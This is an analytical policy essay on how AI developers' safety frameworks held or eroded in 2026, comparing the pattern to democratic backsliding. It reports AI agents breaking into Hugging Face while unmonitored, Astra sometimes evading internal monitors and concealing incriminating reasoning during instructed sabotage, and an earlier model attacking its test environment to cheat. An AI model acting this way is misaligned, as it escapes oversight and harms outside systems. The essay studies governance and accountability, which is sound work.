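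Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The framework covers significant agents that the company uses only internally, provided they substantially advance the capability frontier. Staff must therefore estimate a prototype's abilities before they know whether to run the tests that would measure them.

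According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a cybersecurity tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and responders traced it to the agents. On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. They may have had good reasons, since tests of hacking ability produce a lot of activity that looks suspicious. But they made this decision while responding to an alert during a shift, outside the formal process in which advisers review reports and leadership decides.

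### Astra and the August response

OpenAI's response to the intrusion overlapped with its assessment of Astra, which had no part in the intrusion.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the intrusion | Paused certain frontier training for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
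| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run on hold, and said it would change the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

News reports described Astra both as Critical and as close to Critical, and each description was accurate at the time of the OpenAI statement it was based on. In August, OpenAI had only preliminary evidence. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) later said the company believed the model met the Critical threshold, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms the rating.

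The framework appears to have constrained OpenAI in the case of its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. Astra had not hacked anyone, but a capability assessment led the company to stop work it would otherwise have continued.

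The new controls were also expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored, and reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from securing the company's test environments. At launch, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

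It is less certain how much of this was due to the framework. OpenAI had several reasons to tighten security after a public and embarrassing intrusion, and it attributes the two-week training pause to the intrusion. The measures it introduced specifically for Astra on 7 August are better evidence of the framework's effect, because OpenAI linked them to the capability threshold. But a company that had just lost control of one model might have treated the next one more carefully without any written rule.

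OpenAI also did not completely halt Astra's development. Some training and testing continued because it met the stricter security rules. Before September, the company could say that the duty to halt did not strictly apply because it had not yet confirmed a Critical rating. In February, however, it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High on the same grounds, that it could not rule out the capability. If it had fully followed that practice, it would have stopped all further development of Astra until it had specified the necessary standards.

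OpenAI had already judged the safeguards adequate when it declared Astra Critical, so the declaration did not stop any work. The company explained that it had gathered more evidence and run more tests since August, which is a normal reason for a delay. Outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence became conclusive only then or whether OpenAI held back the formal rating until it would no longer be disruptive.

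They also had no published standard for checking the safeguards. OpenAI had left the Critical standard for later in version 2 of the framework, and it described Astra's protections in announcements and a system card instead of adding the standard. Some of the results it published were encouraging. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests with prompts designed to defeat its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests and Astra never did.

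However, OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when researchers instructed it to carry out sabotage, and that it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating reasoning. The company released the model anyway, arguing that the model's good alignment was the main protection and monitoring was a second layer. That decision may have been sound, but it rested on OpenAI's own judgement of what "sufficiently minimize" means.

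OpenAI's practice became stricter in at least one important respect while the framework's text stayed the same. In June, on-call staff could let a test continue after an alert. Under the August rules, the highest-priority alerts go to safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff still use judgement, but they are now expected to pause when unsure. Someone who followed only the framework would have missed both this improvement and the underestimated prototype.

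### What happened to the rewrite

OpenAI announced a rewrite in August but appears not to have published a successor to version 2 by early December 2026. Its *Safety* news page lists nine posts between 7 October and 9 November, none of them a new framework.

The company has instead published its new approach in parts. In late September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It called its guidelines initial and wrote that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the company's protections from training to release. Earlier, in May 2026, OpenAI had published the similarly named Frontier Governance Framework to explain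 how its practices match new legal requirements. That document was not the rewrite, and in it OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach.

OpenAI has delayed rewriting the framework, so Version 2's halt clause is still in place. But the company had expected to update the framework before reaching the Critical level, and it did not. This is not a breach, because the company had only forecast the update and not promised it. Many of the protections OpenAI now relies on are not in the framework, so the company could drop one without amending the framework.

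### Disputed cases at other companies

xAI has the clearest case of a company not following a stated limit. According to Gallagher, about a week after publishing its August 2025 framework, with the 50 percent limit on dishonest answers in the MASK test, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9 percent. The company explained that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit did not apply. Gallagher replies that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on its own, as coding models increasingly do. If the framework contained no exception for coding models, this was a breach, since a limit with a number in it leaves little to interpret.

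xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 percent, just inside the limit. The rule may have prompted the company to make the model more honest, or the company may have improved the model's performance on this test in particular. A result one point below a limit is consistent with both.

Google's case depends on missing information. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, the company updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

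When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that further safety evaluations by Google had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on that newer model. The inference is reasonable but does not establish a breach. Google may have done the required tests before the launch without publishing them, and a duty to evaluate does not always include a duty to publish the results.

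Anthropic's experience helps explain how such decisions can go wrong without anyone intending to break a rule. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky, who helped design the company's original policy, describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Under that policy, finding that the systems had those capabilities could have forced a pause. Karnofsky does not think the pressure led the company to make unreasonable judgements. He was defending the removal of the pause commitment, so he had some reason to emphasise the pressure, but his remark also reflects poorly on his own company's process.

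If his account is right, attaching a severe consequence to a test can weaken the test. Staff who know that a result would stop the company's main project have a reason to look for another explanation, and they can usually find one if the test is ambiguous.

### Which rules had force

The classification of each case depends partly on facts that only the companies have.

| Case | Best classification | Evidence that could change it |
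|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Disputed reading | A reliable test showing that the model had long-range autonomy |
| OpenAI's prototype | Possible undeclared crossing | Test results showing that it fell short of Critical |
| GPT-6 Astra | Rule that worked, without a full halt | Records showing that OpenAI had already planned the same measures because of the intrusion |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Probable breach | Wording in xAI's framework that exempted coding models |
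| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Unresolved | The dates and scope of Google's additional evaluations |

Astra is the strongest example of a framework constraining a company, but GPT-5.3-Codex is another. OpenAI rated the model High as a precaution, which led it to add protections against misuse by outsiders, including identity checks for people who often use the model's riskier hacking abilities. The rating therefore limited what customers could do, though OpenAI read the clause on its own internal use more narrowly.

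In both examples, OpenAI first accepted that the model might have reached the threshold. Where frameworks had less force, the company had usually decided earlier that the rule did not cover the model, or had not recognised what the model could do. Outsiders checking whether a framework still works should therefore look closely at how the company decides whether a threshold applies. Five cases, most of them publicised by a watchdog group, cannot show how often these decisions go wrong.

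None of the five fully matches executive aggrandizement. The February dispute comes closest, because OpenAI's reading allowed it to use a powerful model internally without safeguards that critics believed were required. But the Safety Advisory Group supported the company's finding on autonomy, so leaders do not seem to have overruled an internal check. The June alert and the unmonitored prototype look more like mistakes than attempts to gain power.

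OpenAI has also kept to its reading when doing so was to its disadvantage. In Astra's system card, it wrote that the framework required safeguards even for internal deployment because the model had both cyber capabilities and the ability to act autonomously, the same combination OpenAI had described in February. A company that reinterpreted its rules to suit each release could have found a reason why Astra did not qualify either.

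## Do other explanations fit the record better?

OpenAI's June alert and its unmonitored prototype looked more like mistakes than attempts to gain power, and many revisions to the written frameworks may have ordinary causes too. A company might loosen a rule because the rule was bad, because competitors had loosened theirs, or because staff had stopped noticing small departures from it. It might also keep a framework mainly for show. These explanations overlap, but they lead to different expectations about which rules change and who benefits.

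### Learning

Companies wrote their first frameworks before anyone had much experience testing models for catastrophic risks. Some of their rules were probably badly calibrated, and developers may simply have corrected them. Anthropic's three-month testing interval and fixed sixfold buffer, which it dropped in October 2024, are plausible examples.

If the early rules were wrong in various ways, corrections should tighten some and loosen others. They should also follow test results, and the company should explain them readily. But in Zhu's count, about three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them. Learning could still explain this if the first frameworks promised too much, which is possible because their writers were guessing about unfamiliar dangers. The imbalance is also weaker evidence than the hundreds of changes suggest, because they come from only 12 revisions,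 nine of which weakened more than they strengthened. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, nine or more would have mostly weakened commitments about 7 percent of the time.

How companies changed their numerical thresholds is a better test. Zhu notes that companies repeatedly removed figures that outsiders could check. Naver had aimed to test its systems quarterly, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. It dropped that trigger and announced that separate criteria for context, use case and impact would replace it. Anthropic had required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with gains in efficiency. Version 3.0 replaced this requirement with a report every three to six months, and Anthropic announced the new schedule without mentioning that it had removed the old trigger.

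A company that learns a number is wrong should replace it with something better. Naver arguably did, and Anthropic later gave its automated-research threshold a fairly exact definition. Google DeepMind removed its "2x" example and supplied no other figure, so learning is a weaker explanation for that change.

### Competition

A safeguard that takes time or money hurts a developer less if its rivals adopt it too. If competition explains the revisions, companies should mostly loosen their commitments to such safeguards, the loosening should spread from one company to the next, and companies should restore the commitments once their rivals face similar rules.

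The clauses about competitors fit this explanation fairly well. In February 2025, Google DeepMind's framework let rivals' behaviour affect its recommended security levels. OpenAI allowed for competitors in its safeguards in April, Google DeepMind extended the idea to release decisions in September, and Anthropic built its delay conditions around competitors in February 2026. Imitation would produce this sequence, but so would market pressure on all three companies at once. Anthropic also named competition as a main reason for giving up its promise to pause, though a company might cite competition to avoid giving less flattering reasons.

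Competition is a poor explanation for changes that bring little competitive advantage. Google DeepMind saved no computing power by removing the names of its councils, and Microsoft gained little on its rivals by discussing improvements once a year instead of twice. Governance commitments changed more often than any other category in Zhu's data. If most of those changes freed executives from a particular overseer, competition alone could not account for them. Zhu has published the coding of every change, so anyone could count how many did.

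Competitive pressure does not determine every decision either. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next model even though its chief executive believed that other American developers were only months away.

### Decoupling

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, whether or not those structures improve the work. A company with safety rules and a safety department can defend itself against a charge of negligence. Managers whose plans fail can point to an economic forecast as proof that they were prudent, even if nobody read it.

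Following all these rules closely would often get in the way of practical work. Organisations therefore keep the structure on display but decouple it from the work. They delegate to professionals, leave goals vague and avoid inspection. Boards and government agencies often help by taking the structure at face value. Nobody has to be lying, and Meyer and Rowan call the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent". People who assume their colleagues are acting in good faith may work hard to make things turn out well.

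Meyer and Rowan's explanation seems to fit AI safety frameworks. Sixteen companies committed to them at one summit, and the documents share an outline although practice differs. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a framework has made a catastrophe less likely, and Meyer and Rowan expect appearances to matter most when results are hard to judge.

But decoupling gives a company little reason to weaken its text. If the company's work does not follow the rules, strict rules barely constrain it and still impress outsiders. A company that deletes a promise to pause presumably thinks the promise might have affected its work. Meyer and Rowan say that an organisation can instead admit that its structure does not suit its work, or promise reform, and Anthropic did something like both in version 3.0. But they consider these solutions inferior, because an open admission damages the organisation's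 legitimacy. Anthropic's candour is therefore evidence against decoupling, at least for the pause commitment.

California has required large developers to follow their published frameworks since January 2026, so a company whose practice had always been looser than its framework might weaken the text to match. If so, weakenings should have become more common after the law took effect. In Zhu's data, they fell from 78 percent of changes to existing commitments before that date to 72 percent afterwards. The comparison rests on few revisions, and companies may have acted before the law took effect, but it does not support this explanation.

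The record is mixed. Anthropic opened itself to scrutiny by giving METR confidential evidence, and METR publicly disagreed with part of the company's assessment. Anthropic also publishes a changelog for a companion document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, but has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers cannot check the changelog against them.

### Small departures that nobody adds up

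The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, because rubber-like O-rings failed to seal a joint in one of its boosters. Engineers had seen O-ring damage on earlier flights. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they tried repeated fixes, including a heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept returning safely.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied these decisions for a 1996 book. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes a sequence that NASA's staff repeated for years: they treated new damage as a possible danger, analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. The first level of damage they accepted became a precedent, and each safe return made the next decision easier. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. The people involved believed they were following the rules, though outsiders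 later saw reckless rule-breaking.

Senior officials failed to intervene because of what Vaughan, in *System Effects*, calls structural secrecy, the way an organisation's structure, and overseers' dependence on other people's information, obscure how serious a problem is. NASA's review before each flight began with thick packages of charts and day-long arguments. By the time the O-ring assessment reached the top level, it had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and the contradictory data had disappeared. Everyone knew about the damage, but the overseers relied on the project's own judgement of how much it mattered.

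NASA halted flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but tolerated ambiguous ones. OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 was similar in one respect. It held back work on Astra after a formal assessment, but its on-call staff had earlier let a hacking evaluation continue despite an ambiguous alert. One alert does not establish normalisation, which would require a series of alerts in which each dismissal made the next one easier.

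Vaughan's explanation also fits changes in practice better than changes to the written rules. Staff who have come to see a departure from a rule as normal do not need to amend it, and amending it would make someone reread its wording. Normalisation could explain why no model ever seems to reach a vague threshold, but it is less convincing for a revision that executives propose and a board approves. It can still contribute to a revision when a company writes an existing habit into its rules. Anthropic's decision to lengthen its testing interval after missing a deadline fits normalisation about as well as it fits learning.

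### Gradual institutional change

Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, begin from the observation that no rule can cover every situation. People compete over what it means and how strictly to enforce it, and the rule may change a great deal without a crisis. They describe four ways this can happen, each of which has a rough counterpart in the AI record:

- Displacement: new rules replace old ones, as when Anthropic replaced its pause commitment with conditional delays.
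- Layering: people add new rules beside the old ones and so alter how the whole works. Meta added 57 commitments in one revision.
- Drift: the rule stays the same, but circumstances change its effect and nobody updates it. OpenAI had still not added a Critical safeguards standard to its framework when Astra reached that level.
- Conversion: people exploit a rule's ambiguity to put it to a different use. OpenAI's reading of its misalignment clause is the nearest case.

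Mahoney and Thelen expect the type of change to depend on how easily defenders of a rule can block changes to it and how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing it.

| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Defenders have a strong veto** | Layering | Drift |
| **Defenders have a weak veto** | Displacement | Conversion |

Under Mahoney and Thelen's theory, companies would be expected to replace precise rules and reinterpret vague ones, because management can amend most AI frameworks without facing a strong veto. Two cases fit: xAI replaced its numerical limit on dishonest answers, and OpenAI reinterpreted a clause that it called ambiguous. But xAI had earlier exempted a coding model from that limit without amending its framework. The many commitments that companies added also fit the theory less well. Mahoney and Thelen expect layering, in which new rules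 are added to old ones, where defenders can protect the old rules, but AI companies often added commitments in the same revision that removed others.

The theory does not predict whether rules will become weaker. A century of piecemeal reforms helped turn Britain's House of Lords from an aristocratic stronghold into a defender of civil liberties. In the United States, Congress deliberately created a weak Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1964. Its officials worked with civil rights groups and the courts to interpret the law broadly, and the country ended up with one of the world's strongest affirmative action systems. On a smaller scale, OpenAI responded more strictly to alerts after August 2026 without changing its written rules.

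Mahoney and Thelen's account therefore describes how executive aggrandizement happens more than it offers a rival explanation. Hungary's government, for example, aggrandized its power by layering new seats onto its constitutional court.

### The predictions beside the record

Meyer and Rowan, Vaughan, and Mahoney and Thelen did not write about AI frameworks, so the table extends their arguments to a new setting.

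| Explanation | Direction | Visibility | Timing near launches | Who gains discretion | Do rules return when pressure eases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive aggrandizement | Weaker checks on leaders | Lawful and often public, with a plausible reason | Before a decision that a check could block | Leaders, at an overseer's expense | Only if leaders' incentives change or opponents force it |
| Learning | Both ways | Open, with evidence | After test results | Technical staff | Only if new evidence supports them |
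| Competition | Weaker, mainly where rules are costly | Open, with rivals as the reason | When a rival is close | The company, within limits set by rivals | Yes, once rivals accept similar rules |
| Decoupling | Text stays strict while practice varies | Text on display, practice hard to inspect | Little connection with the text | Staff who do the work | Text may tighten with little effect on practice |
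| Normalisation and structural secrecy | Practice loosens in small steps | Insiders know but see it as normal | Builds up over many launches | Project teams | They tighten after an accident, then may loosen again |
| Gradual institutional change | Either way | Drift and conversion leave the text alone | No fixed pattern | Whoever can amend or interpret the rule | Only if the balance of power shifts |
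| **The record** | Most changed commitments weaker, many new ones added | Companies described weakenings less clearly | Some suggestive cases | Mostly management | Too few cases to tell |

The timing of a revision gives only limited help in separating these explanations. xAI dropped capability thresholds from its draft a month after releasing a model that exceeded some of them, and Anthropic narrowed a security standard in the month it first applied it. Such cases deserve attention, but if a company releases a major model every two months, any revision will fall within about a month of a launch by chance. Several explanations also predict revisions near a launch, because pre-launch tests can reveal a bad rule or make a good one inconvenient. Knowing whether the old rule would have stopped or delayed that particular model would be more informative.

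The gain in management's discretion is also ambiguous evidence, because management runs the framework and almost any looser rule gives it more freedom, even one loosened for a good reason. If the cause were aggrandizement, a particular overseer should also lose power. Possible examples are Google DeepMind's unnamed councils and Anthropic's 2024 decision to drop the idea of having its board approve evaluations in advance. However, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained authority over external reviews. On present evidence, competition explains the loss of Anthropic's pause commitment better than aggrandizement does, but the changes to governance clauses remain the best place to look for aggrandizement.

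The prediction about whether rules return is the hardest to check, because competition among the leading developers has not eased. Tightening after an incident is not conclusive, because it may not last. After Challenger, NASA improved its tracking of anomalies, let engineers take part in every level of flight review and promised to put safety ahead of schedule. Vaughan reports that budget decisions by the White House and Congress later helped undo some of these improvements. Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a similar history of accepting damage, this time from foam debris.

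### What the silence about weakenings can show

Zhu uses the way companies announce changes to choose between structural secrecy and decoupling. If structural secrecy were responsible, people writing a changelog would record the broad themes they had in mind and overlook individual commitments, but they should be as likely to leave out changes that make the company look good as changes that don't. Under decoupling, an organisation maintains a display for outsiders, so it has a reason to describe what it adds and say less about what it loosens. Because companies were less forthcoming about weakenings, Zhu concludes that decoupling fits better.

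The argument depends on how strictly one defines silence. Under the lenient definition, which counts only changes the company never mentioned, the difference almost disappears. It comes mostly from changes the company partly announced, and Zhu attributes the vagueness of those announcements to structural secrecy. The evidence for decoupling therefore comes mostly from announcements whose vagueness Zhu has already explained another way.

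Structural secrecy may also favour good news more than Zhu allows. When NASA staff condensed their reports for senior officials, they lost the contradictory data and kept the reassuring conclusion. The comparison is loose because those summaries were for superiors rather than the public, but it suggests that ordinary summarising can have this effect without any wish to mislead. Zhu accepts that changelog writers may simply be enthusiastic about their new commitments.

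Large reorganisations could produce the same pattern. One decision to restructure a policy can weaken dozens of commitments at once, and the announcement will naturally describe them as a group, while a new duty is more likely to get its own sentence. Zhu's silent revision rates for each section might have helped to test this if they had separated weakenings from strengthenings.

Even firm evidence that companies play down changes that weaken their safety frameworks would not favor decoupling over other explanations. Leaders who were weakening checks on themselves might play down the changes, and so might any publicity department. Zhu's data also cannot test Meyer and Rowan's central claim, which is about a gap between formal rules and actual work, because the data cover only the rules and the announcements about them.

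### Does aggrandizement require intent?

Bermeo describes backsliding as "a willful turning away from an ideal" and wants scholars to pay more attention to the people who choose it. Yet she treats many of those choices as rational, often defensive responses to incentives. Unlike Stokes's definition of erosion, her definition of executive aggrandizement does not depend on why leaders weaken the checks on them.

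A revised framework shows that someone decided to change a rule, but not why, or whether that person expected the change to take power from an overseer. Zhu uses "silent" only to describe the public record, without implying a motive. The texts can therefore support a claim of aggrandizement in Bermeo's sense if a check on leaders has clearly become weaker, but not in Stokes's sense.

Bermeo's emphasis on incentives also means that a decision can be both a response to competition and an act of aggrandizement. If an executive removes a committee's veto because a rival is about to launch, competition explains the decision, but a check on the executive is still gone. Evidence of commercial pressure therefore does not rule out aggrandizement, just as Correa's fear of removal did not rule it out in Ecuador.

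Normalisation differs more sharply from aggrandizement, because staff repeatedly accept particular anomalies until the check loses its force, without anyone deciding to weaken it. Mahoney and Thelen also allow for changes that no party wanted. If a company's records showed only decisions to accept anomalies, the word "aggrandizement" would be misleading, even if the company's leaders ended up with more freedom.

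### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Vaughan's research shows how much internal records can change an interpretation. She first assumed that Challenger was a case of misconduct, as the presidential commission's report implied, and studied three of the most controversial apparent rule violations. In the thirteenth month, she found that NASA's staff had followed the rules in all three. The commission had been angry, for example, that a manager repeatedly "waived" a formal launch constraint. At NASA, a waiver was a signed and recorded exception that followed an extra engineering review. Vaughan concluded that the disaster resulted from mistake rather than misconduct.

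She could do this because the commission had compelled NASA to hand over its documents, and the National Archives held more than 122,000 pages of them. For AI companies, a much smaller set of records would help:

- Drafts and minutes from before an amendment would show what prompted it. Failed tests of the old rule would point to learning, while discussion of a rival's release would point to competition.
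- Records of dissent would show whether an overseer had objected. Aggrandizement would be much more likely if a safety officer or committee had blocked something and then lost the power to do so. If nobody saw that the rule was becoming weaker, structural secrecy would be more plausible.
- A log of exceptions would show how staff used the rule. A growing series in which each exception cited the last would suggest normalisation. If staff had made important decisions without consulting the framework at all, that would suggest decoupling.

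Some of this material should already exist, because Anthropic has promised to track departures from the safeguards in its Risk Reports, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that leadership can reject. A dated list of rejected recommendations would reveal more about who holds power than another comparison of two versions of a framework. The list would need to include the reasons for each rejection, since outsiders can mistake a properly reviewed exception for a violation, as the presidential commission did with NASA's waivers.

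## What stops gradual erosion in states, and what could stop it in AI companies?

When a democracy begins to decline substantially, it usually breaks down. Using V-Dem's ratings, Nord and Lindberg (2025) count 49 declines since 1994 with a known outcome, 40 of which ended in breakdown. These figures cover every kind of decline, including coups. They exclude cases where opponents stopped a leader before the country's score had fallen much, so they probably understate how often resistance works. More than half of all democracies had no such decline in the period.

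### What the survivors had

*Democracy in Trouble* (Williamson, Akor and Edgell) compares five democracies that survived executive aggrandizement with similar countries that did not. South Korea and Hungary, for example, had almost the same score for electoral democracy (0.84 and 0.86 out of 1) before Lee Myung-bak became South Korea's president in 2008 and Orbán returned to power in 2010. Both leaders restricted civil liberties. South Korea's democracy recovered, but Hungary's had broken down by 2018, according to V-Dem's measure.

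Leaders used much the same tactics in the democracies that survived as in those that broke down, starting with the media and civil society. But in the surviving democracies, the leaders made serious mistakes. Economic mismanagement or high-level corruption led to street protests, and the leaders then overestimated their own popularity and underestimated the institutions that could still remove them. Where democracy broke down, leaders more often escaped blame by directing anger at a common enemy. Williamson and colleagues call these conclusions tentative because they rest on nine cases. Hindsight is also a problem, because a scandal looks like a fatal mistake only if the leader falls.

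A leader's mistake helps opponents only if they still control an institution they can use to exploit it. Kaufman (2025), in *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience*, compared 22 countries that backslid with 13 that avoided backsliding despite electing leaders whose commitment to constitutional limits was doubtful. The governing party won a legislative majority in 20 of the 22, but in only three of the 13. In Czechia, Andrej Babiš led a minority coalition from 2017 to 2021. Parliament defeated his government's plan to abolish the Senate and adopt an electoral system that would have improved his chance of winning a majority.

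Nord and Lindberg write that legislatures can do very little once a decline has started. This is compatible with Kaufman's comparison if a legislature is mainly useful before the leader controls it. Independent courts seem to help at both stages. Kaufman cites a regression analysis in which independent courts predicted democratic survival during backsliding, after accounting for a country's wealth, the age of its democracy and whether its neighbours were democratic.

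Even weak courts have sometimes stopped a leader when members of the governing party also opposed him. The Dominican Republic's constitutional court, which V-Dem's experts rated at about 1 out of 4 for independence, ruled against President Danilo Medina's attempt to run for a third term. Opposition legislators and Medina's rivals in his own party then defeated an amendment that would have overturned the ruling. Term limits also helped to remove leaders in Bolivia, Ecuador and Zambia, because they gave opponents a clear rule to defend. But Chávez in Venezuela and Daniel Ortega in Nicaragua set their limits aside, and Kaufman finds that such rules generally failed without strong opposition and public protest.

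Elections often survive as well. Riedl, McCoy and colleagues point out in *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries* that a leader who governs through a captured legislature needs it to keep functioning, because it makes the leader's changes lawful. Opponents can therefore still win seats, and local governments can give them a base. They lose this chance if they boycott elections, as oppositions in Serbia and Venezuela did.

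### Why recoveries often fail

Nord and Lindberg find that 54 percent of the democracies that broke down after 1994 became democratic again. However, *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) found that nearly 90 percent of recoveries since 1994 did not last five years. More than 80 percent of recoveries before 1994 lasted that long. The only two recent recoveries to last more than five years, in Malawi and Mali, failed in the sixth year.

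These figures cover only countries that stopped being democracies and then returned, so they exclude milder cases such as Poland. Kaufman's list includes such cases, but still only four of the 12 countries where a leader who had eroded democracy left office (Brazil, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador and Moldova) had regained their earlier score by 2024.

Bianchi and colleagues give three explanations. First, the old leader's appointees keep their posts and obstruct reform. Second, the new leaders come to like the powers they have inherited. In Zambia, President Hakainde Hichilema, whom the previous government had jailed, began with reforms but later prevented opposition parties from organising. Third, polarisation and disinformation have made it harder to strengthen democracy anywhere. A reforming government also has to choose how to remove the old appointees. Following the proper procedure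 gives them time to block its programme, but breaking the rules to remove them quickly weakens the respect for law that it came to restore.

Poland's Law and Justice party governed from 2015 to 2023 with about 51 percent of the seats in the lower house. That was too few to rewrite the constitution as Orbán had, so it took the slower route of filling the Constitutional Tribunal, the public broadcasters and other bodies with loyalists. After Donald Tusk's coalition won in 2023, the tribunal obstructed its attempts to free the media from political control, and President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the former governing party, used his veto. Tusk's candidate then narrowly lost the 2025 presidential election, which left the veto with an opponent. Poland's score on the Liberal Democracy Index had fallen from 0.82 to 0.44, and by 2024 it had recovered only to 0.62.

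### Hungary after Orbán

Hungary's new government could move much faster. On 12 April 2026, Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 54 percent of the vote and 70 percent of the seats. Sadurski (2026), in *Special Feature*, points out that Fidesz had won almost the same share of seats with the same share of the vote four years earlier, so the electoral system that had enlarged Orbán's majorities also enlarged Tisza's.

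Tisza needed a majority of that size to undo much of what Orbán had done. According to OSW, a Polish research centre, the constitution reserves around 35 areas, from family policy to taxation, for laws that a simple majority cannot change.

In July, a constitutional amendment ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected. Telex's *Hungarian president signs amendment to Fundamental Law ending his mandate* (2026) reports that the amendment also limited members of parliament to 12 years in office and restored a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which ended the tenure of the court's president, Péter Polt. Sulyok signed the amendment but said his office no longer served as any kind of check. According to the broadcaster DW, Magyar welcomed his departure, saying "the final obstacle" to the government's decisions had gone.

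Human Rights Watch, in *Hungary* (2026), accepted that the government had a mandate to reverse Fidesz's capture of state institutions, but objected to the method. The public had five days to comment on the draft. The constitution already allowed for the president's impeachment, though the Constitutional Court would have conducted it. Human Rights Watch also saw a resemblance to how Fidesz lowered judges' retirement age in 2011, a move the EU's highest court found unlawful the following year. Defenders reply that the situation was exceptional. An essay on Verfassungsblog (2026), a site about constitutional law, calls the change temporary and justified as groundwork for a new constitutional order.

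Unlike in 2011, the age limit revives an older rule, and the amendment also lets the court's judges elect their own president again, which should make the court more independent. But judges who have just seen colleagues lose their posts through an amendment may hesitate to rule against the people who passed it. Sadurski worries that Magyar is using Fidesz's methods against it.

The government plans to write a full constitution, with the wider consultation it promised, and this may be a fairer test. *Hungarian Government Launching Process to Develop New Constitution* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that Magyar announced the start of that work on 2 December. If the new text limits a government with Tisza's majority, it would be better evidence of recovery than how quickly Orbán's appointees left.

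### Which company checks resemble these

An AI company's closest equivalent to an independent legislature is a body that can remove the company's leaders and whose members those leaders do not appoint. One example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which acts through the directors it elects. In Kaufman's cases, it mattered a great deal whether the leader already controlled the legislature when the conflict began. An unfilled Trust seat, or a foundation that shares nearly all its directors with the company it oversees, is therefore more serious than it seems before a conflict begins.

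Numerical limits in a safety framework are somewhat like term limits. When one of xAI's models exceeded the company's limit on dishonest answers, critics could point to the number, but they had no power to keep it in place, and xAI later removed it.

Law and Justice in Poland and Fidesz in Hungary had each captured important institutions, but both still had to face voters in scheduled elections, and both lost. The people whom an AI company's dangerous model might harm have no comparable vote, so regulators, courts and other outside bodies have to provide some of the accountability that voters provide in a democracy.

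Leaders' mistakes are also a worse safeguard in AI than in politics. OpenAI tightened its response to alerts after its models broke into Hugging Face, much as a scandal can lead a parliament to start checking the executive again. But a country can survive the scandal that brings down its president, while a safety framework is supposed to prevent the accident that would prompt the correction.

Recovery should be easier for a company than for a state in one respect. Management can restore a deleted clause as quickly as it deleted it, because no hostile court or president can block the change. Rebuilding a specialist team whose members had left would take longer. A new chief executive who inherited loose rules would also have a reason to keep them, just as Hichilema had a reason to keep the powers of the Zambian presidency.

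### What the law requires when a framework changes

Two sets of rules directly address revisions to safety frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. The requirement applies to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The EU's code of practice requires companies that sign it to reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months. Zhu describes what each set of rules requires after a revision.

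| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must provide | The new framework and a justification | The update and a changelog saying how and why the framework changed |
| Who receives it | The public | The EU's AI Office |
| Deadline | 30 days after a material modification | Five business days |
| Must it list every material change? | No | No |

New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state.

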